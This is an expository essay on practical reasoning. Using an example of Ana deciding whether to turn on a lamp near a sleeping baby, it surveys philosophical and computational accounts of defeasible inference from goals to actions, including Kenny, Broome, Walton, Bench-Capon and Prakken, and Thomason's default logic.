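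This fits Ana's case well, but the logic has odd results. Suppose Ana wants light and we have listed no other goal. Flipping the switch *and throwing her phone out of the window* also guarantees light, so it counts as a satisfactory plan. In general, (*p* ∧ *q*)! follows from *p*! for any *q*. Anscombe thought this was absurd and a sign that something was wrong with the theory. We could exclude the plan by adding Ana's wish to keep her phone, but she could do countless other pointless or destructive things while flipping the switch, and we would have to list a goal against each of them.

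The logic also leaves out inferences to means that are necessary but not sufficient, an exclusion Anscombe called comical. In von Wright's example, A wants to make a hut habitable. Heating it is necessary but may not be enough, because the roof could also be missing. "The hut is heated" then doesn't entail "the hut is habitable", so Kenny's rule doesn't license A to heat it.

Kenny later accepted a criticism from Anscombe. *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* quotes his concession that his logic covered only which states of affairs would satisfy a want. Without a further logic of how to describe actions, he wrote, it was a "wish-fulfilment logic" that would ensnare Midases and be useful only to fairy godmothers. (Midas got his wish that whatever he touched would turn to gold, but this included his food.) So an observer can't assume that Ana intends a plan just because it is satisfactory,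 just as he can't assume that she intends a means just because it is sufficient.

Anscombe's deepest objection, as Small presents it, is that Kenny's special logic for practical reasoning is unnecessary. If its rules are just the rules of deduction in reverse, we already have them. Small compares this to the road between Thebes and Athens, which is the same road in either direction.

### Doing without a special logic

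Aune agrees that practical reasoning doesn't need a logic of its own, but for a different reason. In *The Logic of Practical Reasoning* (1977), he argues that the ordinary logic of statements is enough. Intentions can be realised or unrealised, though not true or false, and the intention "I will flip the switch" is realised exactly when the prediction "I shall flip the switch" is true. So if a prediction follows from other predictions, the matching intention will be realised whenever the matching premises are.

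This works well when Ana has only one means. From "I will get light" and "I shall get light only if I flip the switch", she can deduce "I will flip the switch". If she could also use the torch, she can deduce only "I will flip the switch or use the torch". Aune accepts this and says that choosing between means is normally not a deduction, even when the choice is reasonable and ends a process we rightly call reasoning. The people in Aristotle's passage about deliberation choose the easiest and finest means, but no rule of logic lets them deduce "I will do this" from "this is the easiest".

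Some philosophers have tried to turn such choices into deductions. They say that if Ana chooses the switch because it is easier, her real end was to get light as easily as possible, and the switch was the only means to that. Small thinks this rarely describes people correctly. Ana's end was just to get light, so she could have used the torch without giving up any end.

On Aune's approach, something different also happens when Ana thinks of the baby. Suppose that she can get light only by flipping the switch, and that this would wake the baby. She has the intentions "I will get light" and "I will let the baby sleep". By ordinary logic she can deduce both "I will flip the switch" and "I will not flip the switch". In Kenny's logic, thinking of the baby removed the original conclusion, but here it leaves Ana with a contradiction, which she has to resolve by giving up one of the intentions. The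 logic doesn't determine which one, so we still need an account of how she weighs light against the baby's sleep.

Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, puts the difference between practical and theoretical reasoning in the attitudes that a person reasons with. Suppose you intend to go to a conference and come to believe that you won't be there unless you register in advance. You form the intention to register. Broome writes this as an operation on pairs, each consisting of a proposition and the attitude you have to it:

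- ⟨I shall attend the conference; intention⟩
- ⟨I shall not attend the conference unless I register in advance; belief⟩
- So ⟨I shall register in advance; intention⟩

If we replace "intention" with "belief" throughout, we get ordinary theoretical reasoning about whether you will register. The propositions are the same in both, and the original reasoning is practical only because it ends in an intention.

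Roughly, a rule of theoretical reasoning is correct if the conclusion can be inferred from the premises. Broome thinks that the correctness of practical reasoning has to depend instead on what rationality requires. He proposes that if you intend an end, believe that if a certain means were missing, the end would fail *because* of that, and believe that the means is up to you, then rationality requires you to intend the means. For instance, Ana may believe that if she has light, the baby will wake. But she doesn't believe that the lamp would fail because the baby stayed asleep, so the requirement doesn't commit her to intending to wake the baby.

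Broome's requirement also doesn't apply to Ana's switch if she would use the torch instead. He has no doubt that rationality also requires us to intend what we believe is the best means to an end, but says he doesn't know how to state that requirement accurately.

### What the contrast is with

Practical reasoning is therefore defeasible. The man with the tripes can learn that they have gone bad, or remember that he has already taken a vitamin pill, and reasonably decide not to eat them even though his premises were all true. He might try to protect his conclusion by adding a premise that nothing rules out eating them, much as Audi's version of practical inference does, but he would usually have to take that premise for granted.

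Asarnow argues in *The Reasoning View and Defeasible Practical Reasoning* that practical and theoretical reasoning are both defeasible, so defeasibility does not distinguish them. His argument starts from a puzzle for the view he defends, that a fact is a reason for you to do something if you could reason well from it to an intention to do it. The emperor Caligula wants pleasure and correctly believes that harming innocent people would bring him pleasure. If reasoning from ends to means is good reasoning, Caligula seems to have a reason to harm them. But Asarnow thinks Caligula has no reason to harm them, not even a weak one.

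He blames the puzzle on a mistaken picture of the norms of practical reasoning. He thinks these norms, like those of theoretical reasoning, are characteristically defeasible, and that recognising this lets us keep the link between reasons and reasoning without concluding that Caligula has a reason. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who held a similar view of reasons, was apparently content to say that Caligula has one, but one can accept that practical norms are defeasible without taking a side on that question.

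Theoretical reasoning can also be defeasible, as the swan example shows, so practical reasoning contrasts with *deduction* rather than with theoretical reasoning as a whole. Philosophers who compare the practical syllogism with "Socrates is mortal" can easily miss this, because they are using a deduction to represent all theoretical reasoning. The observer's reasoning about Ana is much closer to the reasoning about swans than to the deduction about Socrates.

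### Ana's reasoning and the observer's

So Ana and the observer both draw defeasible conclusions, but they draw different ones:

| | Ana | The observer |
|---|---|---|
| The want | Her end is to have light | "Ana wants light" is a premise |
| The switch | "Flipping the switch would give me light" | "Ana believes that flipping the switch would give her light" |
| The conclusion | An intention to flip the switch | A belief that Ana intends to flip the switch |

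Ana wants light, but for the reasons Anscombe gave, that want is not one of her premises. The observer has to include it among his, as a fact about her. He would make the same inference even if he wanted the room to stay dark.

The observer has to predict what *Ana* will do, so he needs to know about her as well as about lamps. His position also differs from that of the person who finds XYZ in the soil and predicts growth, who reasons about plants. The equivalent here would be someone who sees the switch go down and predicts that the lamp will come on.

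Anscombe illustrates the difference between the two positions with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If either list doesn't match the basket, the shopper should change what is in the basket, whereas the detective should change his list. Ana's intention is like the shopper's list. If she means to flip the switch and hits the doorbell instead, her mistake is in what she did, and she can correct it by trying again. If the observer thinks she intends to flip the switch and she doesn't, the mistake is in his belief.

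Practical and theoretical reasoning also differ when the considerations are evenly balanced. Suppose the drawer holds two identical torches. Ana can reasonably take either one without having a reason to prefer it. The observer can reasonably conclude only that she will take one of them, not that she will take the one on the left, even though Ana has no better information than he does when she chooses.

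Ana may also fail to be rational. Someone who intends to go to Broome's conference and knows that she has to register may never form the intention to register. This makes her irrational by Broome's requirement, and it leaves an observer who assumed she would form that intention with a false belief. A rule about what it is rational for her to intend helps the observer predict her intentions only if she is likely to follow it.

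Kauppinen gives the example of someone who intends to get his uncle's money and believes that he won't get it unless he kills his uncle. On the view Kauppinen is discussing, rationality requires him not to keep this end and this belief while having no intention to kill. He can meet that requirement either by intending the murder or by giving up on the money. An observer who knows his end and his belief therefore can't be sure which he will do, even if the observer also knows he is rational.

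A person can even be wrong about her own intentions. Broome describes someone who always shops on Fridays. In July she learns that the shops will be closed on the last Friday in August, so she decides to shop the day before. By early August this has slipped her mind, and if asked she would say she will shop on Friday as usual. But when the week comes she will remember, write a list on Wednesday evening and go on Thursday. She intends to go on Thursday all along, though for a while she believes she intends to go on Friday. During that time, a friend who remembered what she said in July could predict what she will do better than she could.

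### When Ana forgets the baby

In the simplest version of Ana's story, she remembers that the baby is asleep, which gives her a reason not to flip the switch. The observer has evidence that she won't flip it once he learns that she wants the baby to stay asleep. The reason and the evidence are easy to confuse here because they arise together and both count against her flipping the switch.

Now suppose that the baby usually sleeps next door, but Ana moved the cot into this room this afternoon because of noise from the street. She has been looking for her keys for half an hour and is late. She comes in talking loudly on the phone and feels for the switch. The observer, who knows about the cot, realises that she has forgotten she moved it.

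The observer should expect Ana to turn on the lamp. She still wants the baby to sleep, in the sense that she would say so at once if asked. The sleeping baby is also still a reason for her not to flip the switch, since facts can count against what we do even when we aren't thinking of them. But because she has forgotten about the baby, that reason is no longer much evidence that she won't flip it. So the observer can correctly think both that she will flip the switch and that she shouldn't.

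Ana reasons sensibly from what she has in mind, but she has left out one of her own goals. The observer left out the same goal at the start, when he knew only about the keys. He risked having a false belief, while she risks waking the baby.

If the observer whispers "the baby!", Ana remembers and again has a reason she can act on, so he has to withdraw his prediction. He already knew about the baby, and his new evidence is that she now remembers.

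An observer can also have evidence that an agent will do something she in fact has no reason to do. Suppose Ana's mother has taken the baby home with her, and the observer knows this but Ana doesn't. Ana then has no reason to stay in the dark for the baby's sake. But she thinks she does, so the observer should expect to find her on the carpet, feeling for her keys.

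## How an overlooked goal overturns the inference

Goals other than the baby's sleep can also upset the observer's conclusion about Ana, in different ways. Depending on the goal, he may have to conclude that she won't flip the switch, or only that he no longer has good grounds for thinking she will. Often he can still conclude something weaker, such as that she will get light somehow.

### Four ways a goal can interfere

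The sleeping baby gives Ana a reason not to flip the switch. If the observer knows that the baby's sleep matters more to her than light, he should conclude that she doesn't have the goal of flipping it. If he doesn't know which matters more, he can't conclude that she has this goal, but she might, because she may be late enough to risk waking the baby. Either way, he should expect her to use a light less likely to disturb the baby if she knows of one.

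Now suppose that there is no baby, but Ana's friend Tom is asleep on the sofa. He has told her to turn on the lamp whenever she needs it, but there is also a torch in the drawer that she could use without waking him. Her wish to let Tom sleep wouldn't keep her from using the lamp if it were her only light, but it is strong enough to make her prefer the torch. If the observer knows about the torch but not about Tom, he can conclude only that she will use one or the other, not that she will flip the switch. Learning about Tom would then show him that she won't flip it. If he knows about Tom but not about the torch, he will wrongly expect her to use the lamp.

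An overlooked goal can also outweigh the end itself. Suppose Ana wants to watch a meteor shower from the window and has sat in the dark for half an hour to let her eyes adjust. Any light, including the torch, would spoil this. If she cares more about the meteors than about finding her keys tonight, she will give up on getting light, so she won't flip the switch or get light in some other way. The observer's premise that Ana wants light is still true if he meant that she would like to have it, but false if he meant that she is set on having it. She may still want to find her keys, in which case he should expect her to feel for them or to look in the morning.

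Finally, goals can compete for time or resources. Suppose Ana is on her way to the switch when she hears milk boiling over in the kitchen. She may well still intend to flip the switch after dealing with the milk, so the observer is wrong only if he concluded that she was about to do it. Or suppose the flat has a prepaid electricity meter and she wants to save the remaining credit for the freezer. Whether she uses the lamp then depends on how much credit she thinks is left. If the observer doesn't know this, his conclusion is unsupported, though five minutes of lamplight would probably make little difference to the freezer.

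### Goals that exclude others

These cases mostly depend on which goal matters more, but people don't always decide by weighing goals. *Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* (2002) applies Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters to reasons for adopting goals, where the premises may include desires.

In the paper's example, a man wants to invest in impressionist painting, which is a reason for him to fly to Paris next weekend and meet a dealer. But he has promised to spend the weekend at the beach with his family. The paper classifies the promise as an undercutting defeater because it is a reason not to act on his desire for paintings, rather than a reason not to go to Paris. The philosopher Joseph Raz calls such a reason "exclusionary". On this view, the promise removes the support for the conclusion that he should adopt the goal of flying to Paris, but doesn't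 show that the conclusion is false.

This classification seems wrong for a promise to be somewhere else. The man can't be at the beach and in Paris at once, so an observer who expects him to keep the promise should predict that he won't fly. The classification would fit better if he had promised his family not to buy any more paintings. That promise would remove this reason for going to Paris, but he might still go to see his sister.

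An observer can go wrong by comparing the strengths of an agent's reasons when one of them is exclusionary. In another of the paper's examples, Antigone believes that the law forbids her to bury her brother and that her religion requires it. She also believes that the decrees of the gods override the laws of kings, so she doesn't need to calculate which choice has the better results. Likewise, if Ana has a rule never to wake the baby, it makes no difference how late she is. Other reasons can still override an exclusionary one. If the paintings became very cheap, the paper suggests, the man might break his promise or renegotiate it.

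### Sixteen questions

An observer could also work through the checklist that Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) build in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* from an example of Kenny's. Someone has to be in London at 4.15, and the 2.30 train would get him there, so he concludes that he will catch it. They note that one can accept his premises and still reject his conclusion, because there may be other ways to get to London, catching the train may stop him from doing something he wants more, or it may have other results that are bad enough to make him give up on London.

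Walton had already attached four critical questions to this kind of argument: whether there are other ways to achieve the goal, whether the agent can do the act, whether she has other goals she should consider, and whether the act has other consequences she should consider. In his theory, the argument creates a presumption in favour of the act, which stands only if the questions people raise have satisfactory answers. Walton seems to have overlooked other goals at first, since his original 1990 list had no question about them.

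Atkinson and her co-authors expand the list because they think "goal" is ambiguous. Suppose someone in Liverpool wants to say goodbye to a friend who is about to leave London for Australia. He could explain taking the train by saying that he wants to be in London by 4.30, that he wants to see his friend, or that friendship requires it. If his goal is to be in London, the alternatives are other ways of getting there, such as driving. If it is to see his friend, he could go to Heathrow instead. If it is friendship, a phone call and an apology might be enough.

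They therefore distinguish the circumstances an act brings about from the goal, which is the part of those circumstances the agent wants, and from the value, which is why she wants it. If Ana flips the switch, the new circumstances include a lit lamp and a brightly lit cot. Her goal is light to search by, and the value might be punctuality. The table applies the sixteen questions to her, in the order used by Bench-Capon and Prakken in *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments*.

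| | Question | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are the circumstances as the agent believes? | Is the room dark, and are her keys missing? |
| 2 | Does the act have the stated consequences? | Will the switch turn on the lamp? |
| 3 | Will these bring about the goal? | Is the lamp bright enough to search by? |
| 4 | Does the goal promote the value? | Will having light help her leave on time? |
| 5 | Are there other ways to get the same consequences? | Can she turn on the lamp at the wall socket? |
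| 6 | Are there other ways to achieve the goal? | Would the torch do? |
| 7 | Are there other ways to promote the value? | Could she leave without her keys? |
| 8 | Does a side effect demote the value? | Will she be even later if the baby wakes? |
| 9 | Does a side effect demote another value? | Will the baby lose its sleep? |
| 10 | Does the act promote another value? | Will the light reassure a neighbour that she is home? |
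| 11 | Does the act preclude another act that would promote another value? | Will the milk boil over while she goes to the switch? |
| 12 | Are the circumstances possible? | Can the room be dark at this hour? |
| 13 | Is the act possible? | Can she reach the switch? |
| 14 | Are the consequences possible? | Is there a lamp to turn on? |
| 15 | Is the goal possible? | Can she see well enough to search without her glasses? |
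| 16 | Is the value legitimate? | Is punctuality worth caring about? |

### What a negative answer does

Questions 9, 10 and 11 bring in Ana's other goals. A "negative" answer is one that counts against the argument, so here it is usually "yes". It can leave all the premises standing. Let R be the current circumstances, A the act, S the resulting circumstances, G the goal and *v* the value. Atkinson and colleagues say that the argument for doing A relies on four statements:

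- R is the case.
- Doing A in R results in S.
- G is true in S.
- G promotes *v*.

A critic who asks question 9 points out that another fact, H, is also true in S and demotes a different value, *w*. For Ana, H is that the baby is awake. All four statements can still be true, but she now has a reason not to flip the switch. This reason rebuts the argument for flipping it, and which argument prevails depends on how she ranks the values.

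A "yes" to question 10 undermines the explanation but not the prediction. Suppose Ana turns on the lamp to reassure her neighbour and would otherwise have felt for her keys in the dark. The observer correctly predicted that she would flip the switch, but he was wrong to think that flipping it was a subgoal of finding her keys.

Question 11 has three versions. Ana may be unable to do both things at once, as with the switch and the milk. The new circumstances may rule out another goal, as a lit room rules out watching the meteors from the window. Or they may rule out every goal that would promote the other value, as they would if she had nowhere else to watch the sky.

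Other goals also affect the answers to questions 5 to 7, which are about alternatives. An argument for using the torch doesn't show that the switch won't work or that there is anything wrong with flipping it. Bench-Capon and Prakken therefore add a third kind of attack to rebutting and undercutting, in which an argument for another way to achieve the same goal defeats the original argument unless the new argument is weaker.

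For example, a judge has to punish an offender by prison, a fine or community service. All three would punish the offender, but the judge also wants to deter others, protect the public and rehabilitate the offender. He believes that prison deters and protects but hinders rehabilitation, that a fine only deters, and that community service rehabilitates but weakens deterrence. If he values rehabilitation more than deterrence and protection combined, he will prefer community service to prison. Whether he also prefers it to the fine depends on whether he values rehabilitation with weaker deterrence more than deterrence alone. If he values them equally, both sentences remain acceptable. So an observer who knows only that the judge wants to punish the offender can't predict the sentence, even though punishment is the judge's most important goal.

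Having other goals does not by itself defeat an inference. Kock (2007), in *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, points out that everyone always has other goals, so the answer to Walton's question about them is always "yes". Nearly every political proposal costs money that could go to something else. If a "yes" were enough to cancel the argument for an act, every argument for doing anything would fail. Kock concludes that there are usually good reasons on both sides, that a reason is still good when others outweigh it, and that people can legitimately disagree about which side is stronger.

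This seems right about arguments over what to do. But "Ana will flip the switch" is either true or false, so the observer can't stop after concluding that there are good reasons on both sides. He has to ask whether any other goal is strong enough, by her standards rather than his, to change what she does.

The observer also needs to know when a doubt is serious enough to answer. Walton (2007), in *Evaluating practical reasoning*, proposes treating each critical question as raising either an assumption of the argument or an exception to it. Roughly, the observer must defend an assumption if challenged, whereas the challenger must show that an exception applies. Interfering goals are better treated as exceptions. The observer has no reason to change his mind merely because she might want something else, since that is true of everyone, but learning that there's a baby in the cot gives him one.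 Walton concedes that the method breaks down when people can't settle who has the burden of proof.

### Why nobody can list all of Ana's goals

The observer could avoid these problems if he had a complete list of Ana's goals and could check each one. The general difficulty is saying when an inference from goals and knowledge to an action is complete in the way that a valid deduction is. Walton calls this the closure problem in *Actions and Inconsistency*.

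A list of goals has no natural end, partly because goals change with circumstances. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, describe someone who wants to visit New Orleans but not to live there. Once he arrives, this goal has to come off his list, and it may have to go back on when he leaves. They prefer to derive goals from a person's values and present situation. Other goals come up only when something threatens them. Ana has probably never thought about keeping paint off the cot, but a leaking tin on the shelf above it would give her that goal at once. A program can have a complete list if its designer fixes its plans and the way it ranks them, but Atkinson and colleagues point out that it can then consider only the options the designer thought of.

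The most important goals may also be the hardest to notice. Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish goals to change something from goals to keep something as it is. Ana's goal of finding her keys is of the first kind, and she is visibly working on it. Her goal of keeping the baby asleep requires no action while the baby sleeps, so an observer may see no sign of it. Yet it may be the stronger goal, since some evidence suggests that people care more about avoiding losses than about making gains. Atkinson and Bench-Capon imagine Mary, who could become rich and famous by taking a job in Australia but would have to live apart from her partner. If she is averse enough to loss, she will stay, even if she ranks money above happiness.

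Asking Ana for her goals wouldn't complete the list either, because people usually state only some of their aims. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Justifying Practical Reasoning*, discuss the argument "We should invade Iraq to depose Saddam", which leaves out why anyone should want Saddam deposed. They suggest that this omission can benefit speakers, since listeners may supply their own reasons. Someone who replies that Saddam has no weapons of mass destruction is assuming, perhaps wrongly, that the goal was to remove them. Ana has no such motive, but if someone asks why she wants light, she will say that she is looking for her keys. She won't add that she also wants the baby to stay asleep, the milk to stay in the pan and the curtains not to catch fire.

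The observer can't fill in the rest by assuming that Ana's goals are the same as his own, though he can often do this with beliefs. Lee and Wilks's *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts* describes ViewGen, a program that models what the participants in a conversation think. ViewGen's default rule is to attribute its own beliefs to anyone else as needed, unless it has evidence to the contrary. For example, its beliefs include that the world is round, so it attributes that belief to John too.

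Lee and Wilks argue that no such rule works for goals and intentions. People drop goals once they have achieved them, so two people who care about the same things may have different goals at any given moment. Goals also tend to go with particular kinds of people. Doctors, for example, have the goals of diagnosing diseases and curing patients. ViewGen therefore attributes goals using stereotypes and reasoning from what people do. A stereotype of parents would help with Ana if the observer knew there was a baby, but it wouldn't include the meteors. Lee and Wilks may overstate the contrast, since an observer can safely assume that nearly everyone wants to avoid burning down the house. But observers are also least likely to overlook the goals that nearly everyone shares.

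### Twenty other goals

Even unlikely interference adds up. Suppose Ana has 20 other goals that could bear on the switch, and that each has a 2% chance of stopping her from flipping it. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the goals stops her is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

So the inference holds only about 67% of the time, even though the observer would be right to dismiss any one of these goals as unlikely to matter. With 35 such goals, it would fail slightly more often than it held. If he finds that ten of the 20 don't interfere, it holds about 82% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why checking some goals is worthwhile even if he can't check them all.

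Independence means that he learns nothing about the other goals from finding out that one interferes. This assumption lets him multiply the probabilities, but it is often unrealistic. The baby's sleep, Tom's sleep and the neighbours' sleep are all likely to matter on the same nights. Without independence, the inference could hold anywhere from 60% to 98% of the time. It would hold 98% of the time if all 20 goals interfered on exactly the same 2% of occasions, and 60% of the time if no two ever interfered on the same occasion, because their chances would then add up to 40%.

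In a less extreme case, suppose interference is possible only on the one night in ten when people are asleep nearby, and each goal then has an independent 20% chance of interfering. Each goal's overall chance is still 2%, but the inference now holds about 90% of the time. It almost always fails when people are asleep nearby, so an observer who can tell that someone is asleep can't rely on the 90% figure.

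The calculation also assumes that each goal either stops Ana by itself or has no effect. But two goals that are each too weak to stop her can do so together. She might be willing to wake Tom or use up some of the credit on the meter for the sake of her keys, but not both.

### Putting every goal into the premises

One remedy is to require the premises to cover everything the actor wants. Atkinson and colleagues discuss a version based on the philosopher John Searle's work, though Searle himself didn't think it satisfactory. For Ana it would run:

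- Taking everything into account, I want light.
- Flipping the switch is the best way to get it, again taking everything into account.
- So I will flip the switch.

If Ana's premises take everything into account, the baby can't defeat her conclusion, because she has already considered it. But she has limited time and information, so she can't consider everything, and she doesn't always know what she thinks is best before she starts reasoning. According to Atkinson and colleagues, Searle argues that a ranking of preferences is more often a product of practical reasoning than an input to it. If Ana has never had to choose between her keys and the baby's sleep, there may be no ranking for the observer to discover until Ana has thought about it.

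This remedy moves the observer's uncertainty from the inference to a premise. If he adds the premise that none of Ana's other goals will stop her, his conclusion follows much more securely. But in the example with 20 independent goals, that premise has a 67% chance of being true, so he should be no more confident in his conclusion than before.

Listing every goal can also leave no acceptable plan. Kenny's logic, for example, requires a plan to satisfy all the goals on the list. If Ana wants to have light, keep her eyes adapted to the dark and keep the baby asleep, no plan qualifies, even though she will still do something.

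### Choosing a plan that fits

*Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) offers a remedy that allows for conflict between ends. It argues that inferences from a desired end to a means *necessary* for it are defeasible, even though they look like the safest kind. On its account, these inferences lead to adopting a plan, much as other inferences lead to adopting an explanation. A plan should satisfy at least some of the agent's important ends, be consistent with her other ends, and rule out as few of them as possible.

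A rational plan can rule out some of the things the agent wants, just as a good explanation can leave some facts unexplained. If Ana's plan rules out light, she won't flip the switch even if that is the only way to get light. In 1963 von Wright would have said that she no longer wanted to bring about the light. On the newer account, she can still want it and rationally adopt a plan that does without it.

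Suppose Ana wants to find her keys tonight, catch the last bus, let the baby sleep, and save the torch's batteries for the walk home.

| Plan | Ends it rules out |
|---|---|
| Turn on the lamp | The baby's sleep |
| Use the torch | Saving the batteries |
| Search by touch | Catching the bus |
| Go to bed | Finding the keys tonight, catching the bus |

Going to bed ranks last, but each of the other plans rules out one end, so counting ends doesn't decide between them. The count also depends on how we divide her ends. If "the baby sleeps" and "Ana doesn't have to spend an hour settling the baby" are separate ends, using the lamp rules out two. Ana needs to compare how much the ends matter to her, and she will probably decide that the batteries matter least and use the torch.

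Now suppose the observer knows only about the keys and the bus. The lamp and the torch fit these goals equally well, so he can conclude that she will probably use one of them. If he learns about the baby, he should expect the torch. If he then learns about the batteries, he should probably still expect the torch, though with less confidence. At each stage he may conclude that a plan best fits the goals he knows about, and he may predict that she will adopt it if he has reason to think he has found the goals that matter. Throughout, he may also conclude that her wish to find her keys gives her some reason to turn on the lamp.

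He can look for the goals that matter by asking what the lamp would change and which of those changes Ana would mind, rather than what she wants in general. The lamp would light the whole room, use some electricity and be visible from the street. This list has no definite end either, but it is far shorter than a list of everything she cares about, and it would lead him to the cot fairly quickly. The torch lights only a small patch of carpet, so it is likely to conflict with fewer of the goals he doesn't know about.

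On this account, even a conclusion that Ana *won't* do something can be revised. In Kenny's logic, adding a goal can rule out plans but can never restore one that was ruled out. If we instead judge plans by how well they fit, a new goal can do either. Suppose the baby has a rash, and the doctor has asked Ana to check the rash's colour tonight, which she can't do by torchlight. The observer had good reason to think she would leave the lamp off for the baby's sake, but now he should expect her to turn it on.

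## Formal systems that draw the conclusion and withdraw it

A program that reasons about Ana must be able to conclude that she has the goal of flipping the switch and then, when given the information about the baby, withdraw that conclusion without giving up any of its premises. Ordinary deduction doesn't allow this, but several formal systems do. They differ in where they represent the information about the baby and in what determines whether its sleep or the light takes priority.

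### Arguments for and against the switch

Bench-Capon and Prakken write an agent's causal beliefs as defeasible rules. For example, "flip ⇒ light" means that flipping the switch normally gives light. D stands for desire, so D(light) means that Ana wants light. If *a* is an act, *r* a circumstance and *p* a state of affairs, their positive practical syllogism is:

a ∧ r ⇒ p, D(p), r ⤳ D(a)

If doing *a* in circumstance *r* brings about *p*, the agent wants *p*, and *r* holds, then she has a reason to want to do *a*. The wavy arrow marks a step that other arguments can defeat. The negative practical syllogism is:

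a ∧ r ⇒ ¬p, D(p), r ⤳ ¬D(a)

Here *a* would prevent something Ana wants, which gives her a reason not to want to do *a*. The conclusion, ¬D(flip), is fairly weak because it means only that Ana lacks the desire to flip the switch, not that she wants it left alone, which would be D(¬flip).

If the program's only facts are that Ana wants light and that flipping the switch would provide it, the positive syllogism gives D(flip), and there is no argument against it.

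Adding the rule "Torch ⇒ light" gives an argument for D(torch), which competes with the argument for the switch because both serve the same goal. Neither argument is weaker, so each defeats the other. The program then looks for positions (technically, "preferred extensions"), which are the largest sets whose arguments don't defeat one another and together defeat any outside argument that defeats one of them. There are two, one in which Ana wants to flip the switch and one in which she wants to use the torch. An argument that belongs to every position is "justified", and one that belongs to only some is "defensible". The torch therefore changes the argument for the switch from justified to defensible, even without the baby. Bench-Capon and Prakken leave the choice between such positions to something outside the logic.

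The negative syllogism gives the program an argument for ¬D(flip). Flipping the switch with the baby in the room would wake it, Ana wants it to stay asleep, and it is in the room. The example becomes harder if she also wants to save the torch's batteries for the walk home, which gives the program an argument for ¬D(torch).

Bench-Capon and Prakken compare arguments by the values that they promote and demote. In the simplest case, each goal counts as its own value:

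| Argument | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| For flipping the switch | Light | The baby's sleep |
| Against flipping the switch | The baby's sleep | Nothing |
| For using the torch | Light | Saving the batteries |
| Against using the torch | Saving the batteries | Nothing |

Their model is meant to find the best way to achieve a goal that the agent has already settled on. They therefore give that goal overriding importance, since an act that doesn't achieve it can't be an answer. If Ana is set on having light, the arguments for the switch and the torch defeat the arguments against them, which leaves a choice between the two. If she would rather use up the batteries than wake the baby, the argument for the torch defeats the argument for the switch. Nothing then defeats the argument against the switch. The program ends with a single position, in which Ana wants to use the torch and doesn't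 want to flip the switch.

Without the torch, the same procedure gives a worse result. Light still outranks everything else, so the program concludes that Ana wants to flip the switch however much she cares about the baby. That would be right for someone determined to have light whatever the consequences. An observer who doesn't know that Ana is that determined should stop treating light as overriding and use her ordering of values instead. The program then withdraws D(flip) if the baby's sleep ranks higher and keeps it if light does. If the ordering doesn't decide between them, there are again two positions. Bench-Capon and Prakken acknowledge that future work needs to relax the restriction to goals already chosen.

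### Adding up reasons

An agent can also have several reasons for the same act. If Ana has to check the baby's rash under a bright light, she has a second reason to flip the switch. The model has to combine this with her reason to look for her keys before it compares the switch with the torch, and it does so with an "accrual" rule. Each practical syllogism labels its conclusion with the premises it used, and the accrual rule merges all the labelled conclusions about the same act into one unlabelled conclusion. The argument for the switch then promotes both light and the rash check. If Ana cares enough about the check, the switch defeats the torch even though the baby will wake.

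Another rule prevents the program from using only some of the reasons when it could use all of them. The rule is needed because two reasons can be weaker together than either is alone. For example, Ana might have a reason to go to a party if Tom is going and a reason to go if his ex-wife is going, but a good reason to stay at home if both are going.

The example of the judge choosing between prison, a fine and community service relies mainly on accrual. The argument for prison, for instance, combines the reasons that it punishes, deters and protects the public. The judge has to punish the offender somehow, so punishment has overriding importance, and the arguments against prison and community service fail. The three sentences then compete as alternatives, and community service wins if the judge cares enough about rehabilitation.

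Bench-Capon and Prakken point out that this doesn't settle what the judge should do overall. He might want to impose community service and add a fine as a deterrent. But the argument for community service defeats the argument for the fine, so the model has no undefeated argument for imposing both. One could take community service as settled and then ask how best to deter others, but the answer would then depend on the order in which the judge considered his goals. An observer would have the same trouble with someone who wanted to use the torch to find her keys and then turn on the lamp to read.

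The judge's reasoning also depends on facts. If community service rehabilitates only motivated offenders, a judge who argues for it must also argue that this offender is motivated, and evidence that he isn't would defeat both arguments. Similarly, if the observer learns that the cot is empty, the negative syllogism no longer applies to the switch.

### Desires as defaults

Thomason's *Desires and Defaults* (2000) starts from a different logic, the default logic of the computer scientist Raymond Reiter. In this logic, a default such as A ↪ C lets a reasoner who accepts A conclude C, unless C is inconsistent with her other conclusions. Thomason uses defaults for desires as well as beliefs.

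A default expresses a prima facie attitude, which has some force but may be overridden when it conflicts with another. Suppose you asked your daughter to turn off the porch light, but it was on when you last saw it. You have a prima facie belief that it is off and another that it is on. Since your daughter is fairly reliable, you believe, all things considered, that it is off. Similarly, you might like to take a long holiday and also like to save more money this year, but be unable to do both. These are prima facie desires, which Thomason calls wishes. The ones that remain as practical goals are all-things-considered desires, or wants.

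To put Ana's case into this logic, let her have two beliefs that she won't reconsider tonight. She can get light only by flipping the switch, and flipping it would wake the baby:

- light → flip
- flip → ¬asleep

If the observer knows only about her desire for light, he adds one default, with ⊤ for something that is always true and D to mark a desire:

- ⊤ ↪ᴰ light

No belief rules out light, so the default applies, and "flip" follows from the first belief. The result is an extension, a consistent set of conclusions that the program can't add to by applying more defaults. This is the only extension, and in it Ana flips the switch.

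The baby adds a second desire:

- ⊤ ↪ᴰ asleep

Now the result depends on which default the program applies first. If it starts with light, it concludes that Ana flips the switch and that the baby wakes, so it can no longer apply the default for sleep. If it starts with sleep, it concludes that she doesn't flip the switch and has no light, which blocks the default for light. So there are two extensions:

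- light, flip, ¬asleep
- ¬light, ¬flip, asleep

Before, there was only one extension, and it contained the conclusion that Ana flips the switch. Now there are two, and only one of them contains it. A "credulous" reasoner may pick either extension and accept everything in it. A "sceptical" reasoner accepts only what both contain, which here is little more than the conclusion that Ana will get exactly one of the two things she wants.

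Suppose the torch would also give light and wouldn't wake the baby. The first belief becomes "light → flip or torch". Light and sleep are now compatible, so the program applies both defaults without ranking Ana's desires. In the only extension, she uses the torch and leaves the switch alone.

### Keeping out wishful thinking

Treating desires like beliefs could let an agent conclude that something is true because he wants it to be. Thomason imagines a hiker who thinks it will rain and that he will get wet if it does, but who would rather stay dry. If his desire counted as much as his beliefs, he could conclude that he will stay dry. The logic therefore gives belief defaults priority over desire defaults when they conflict.

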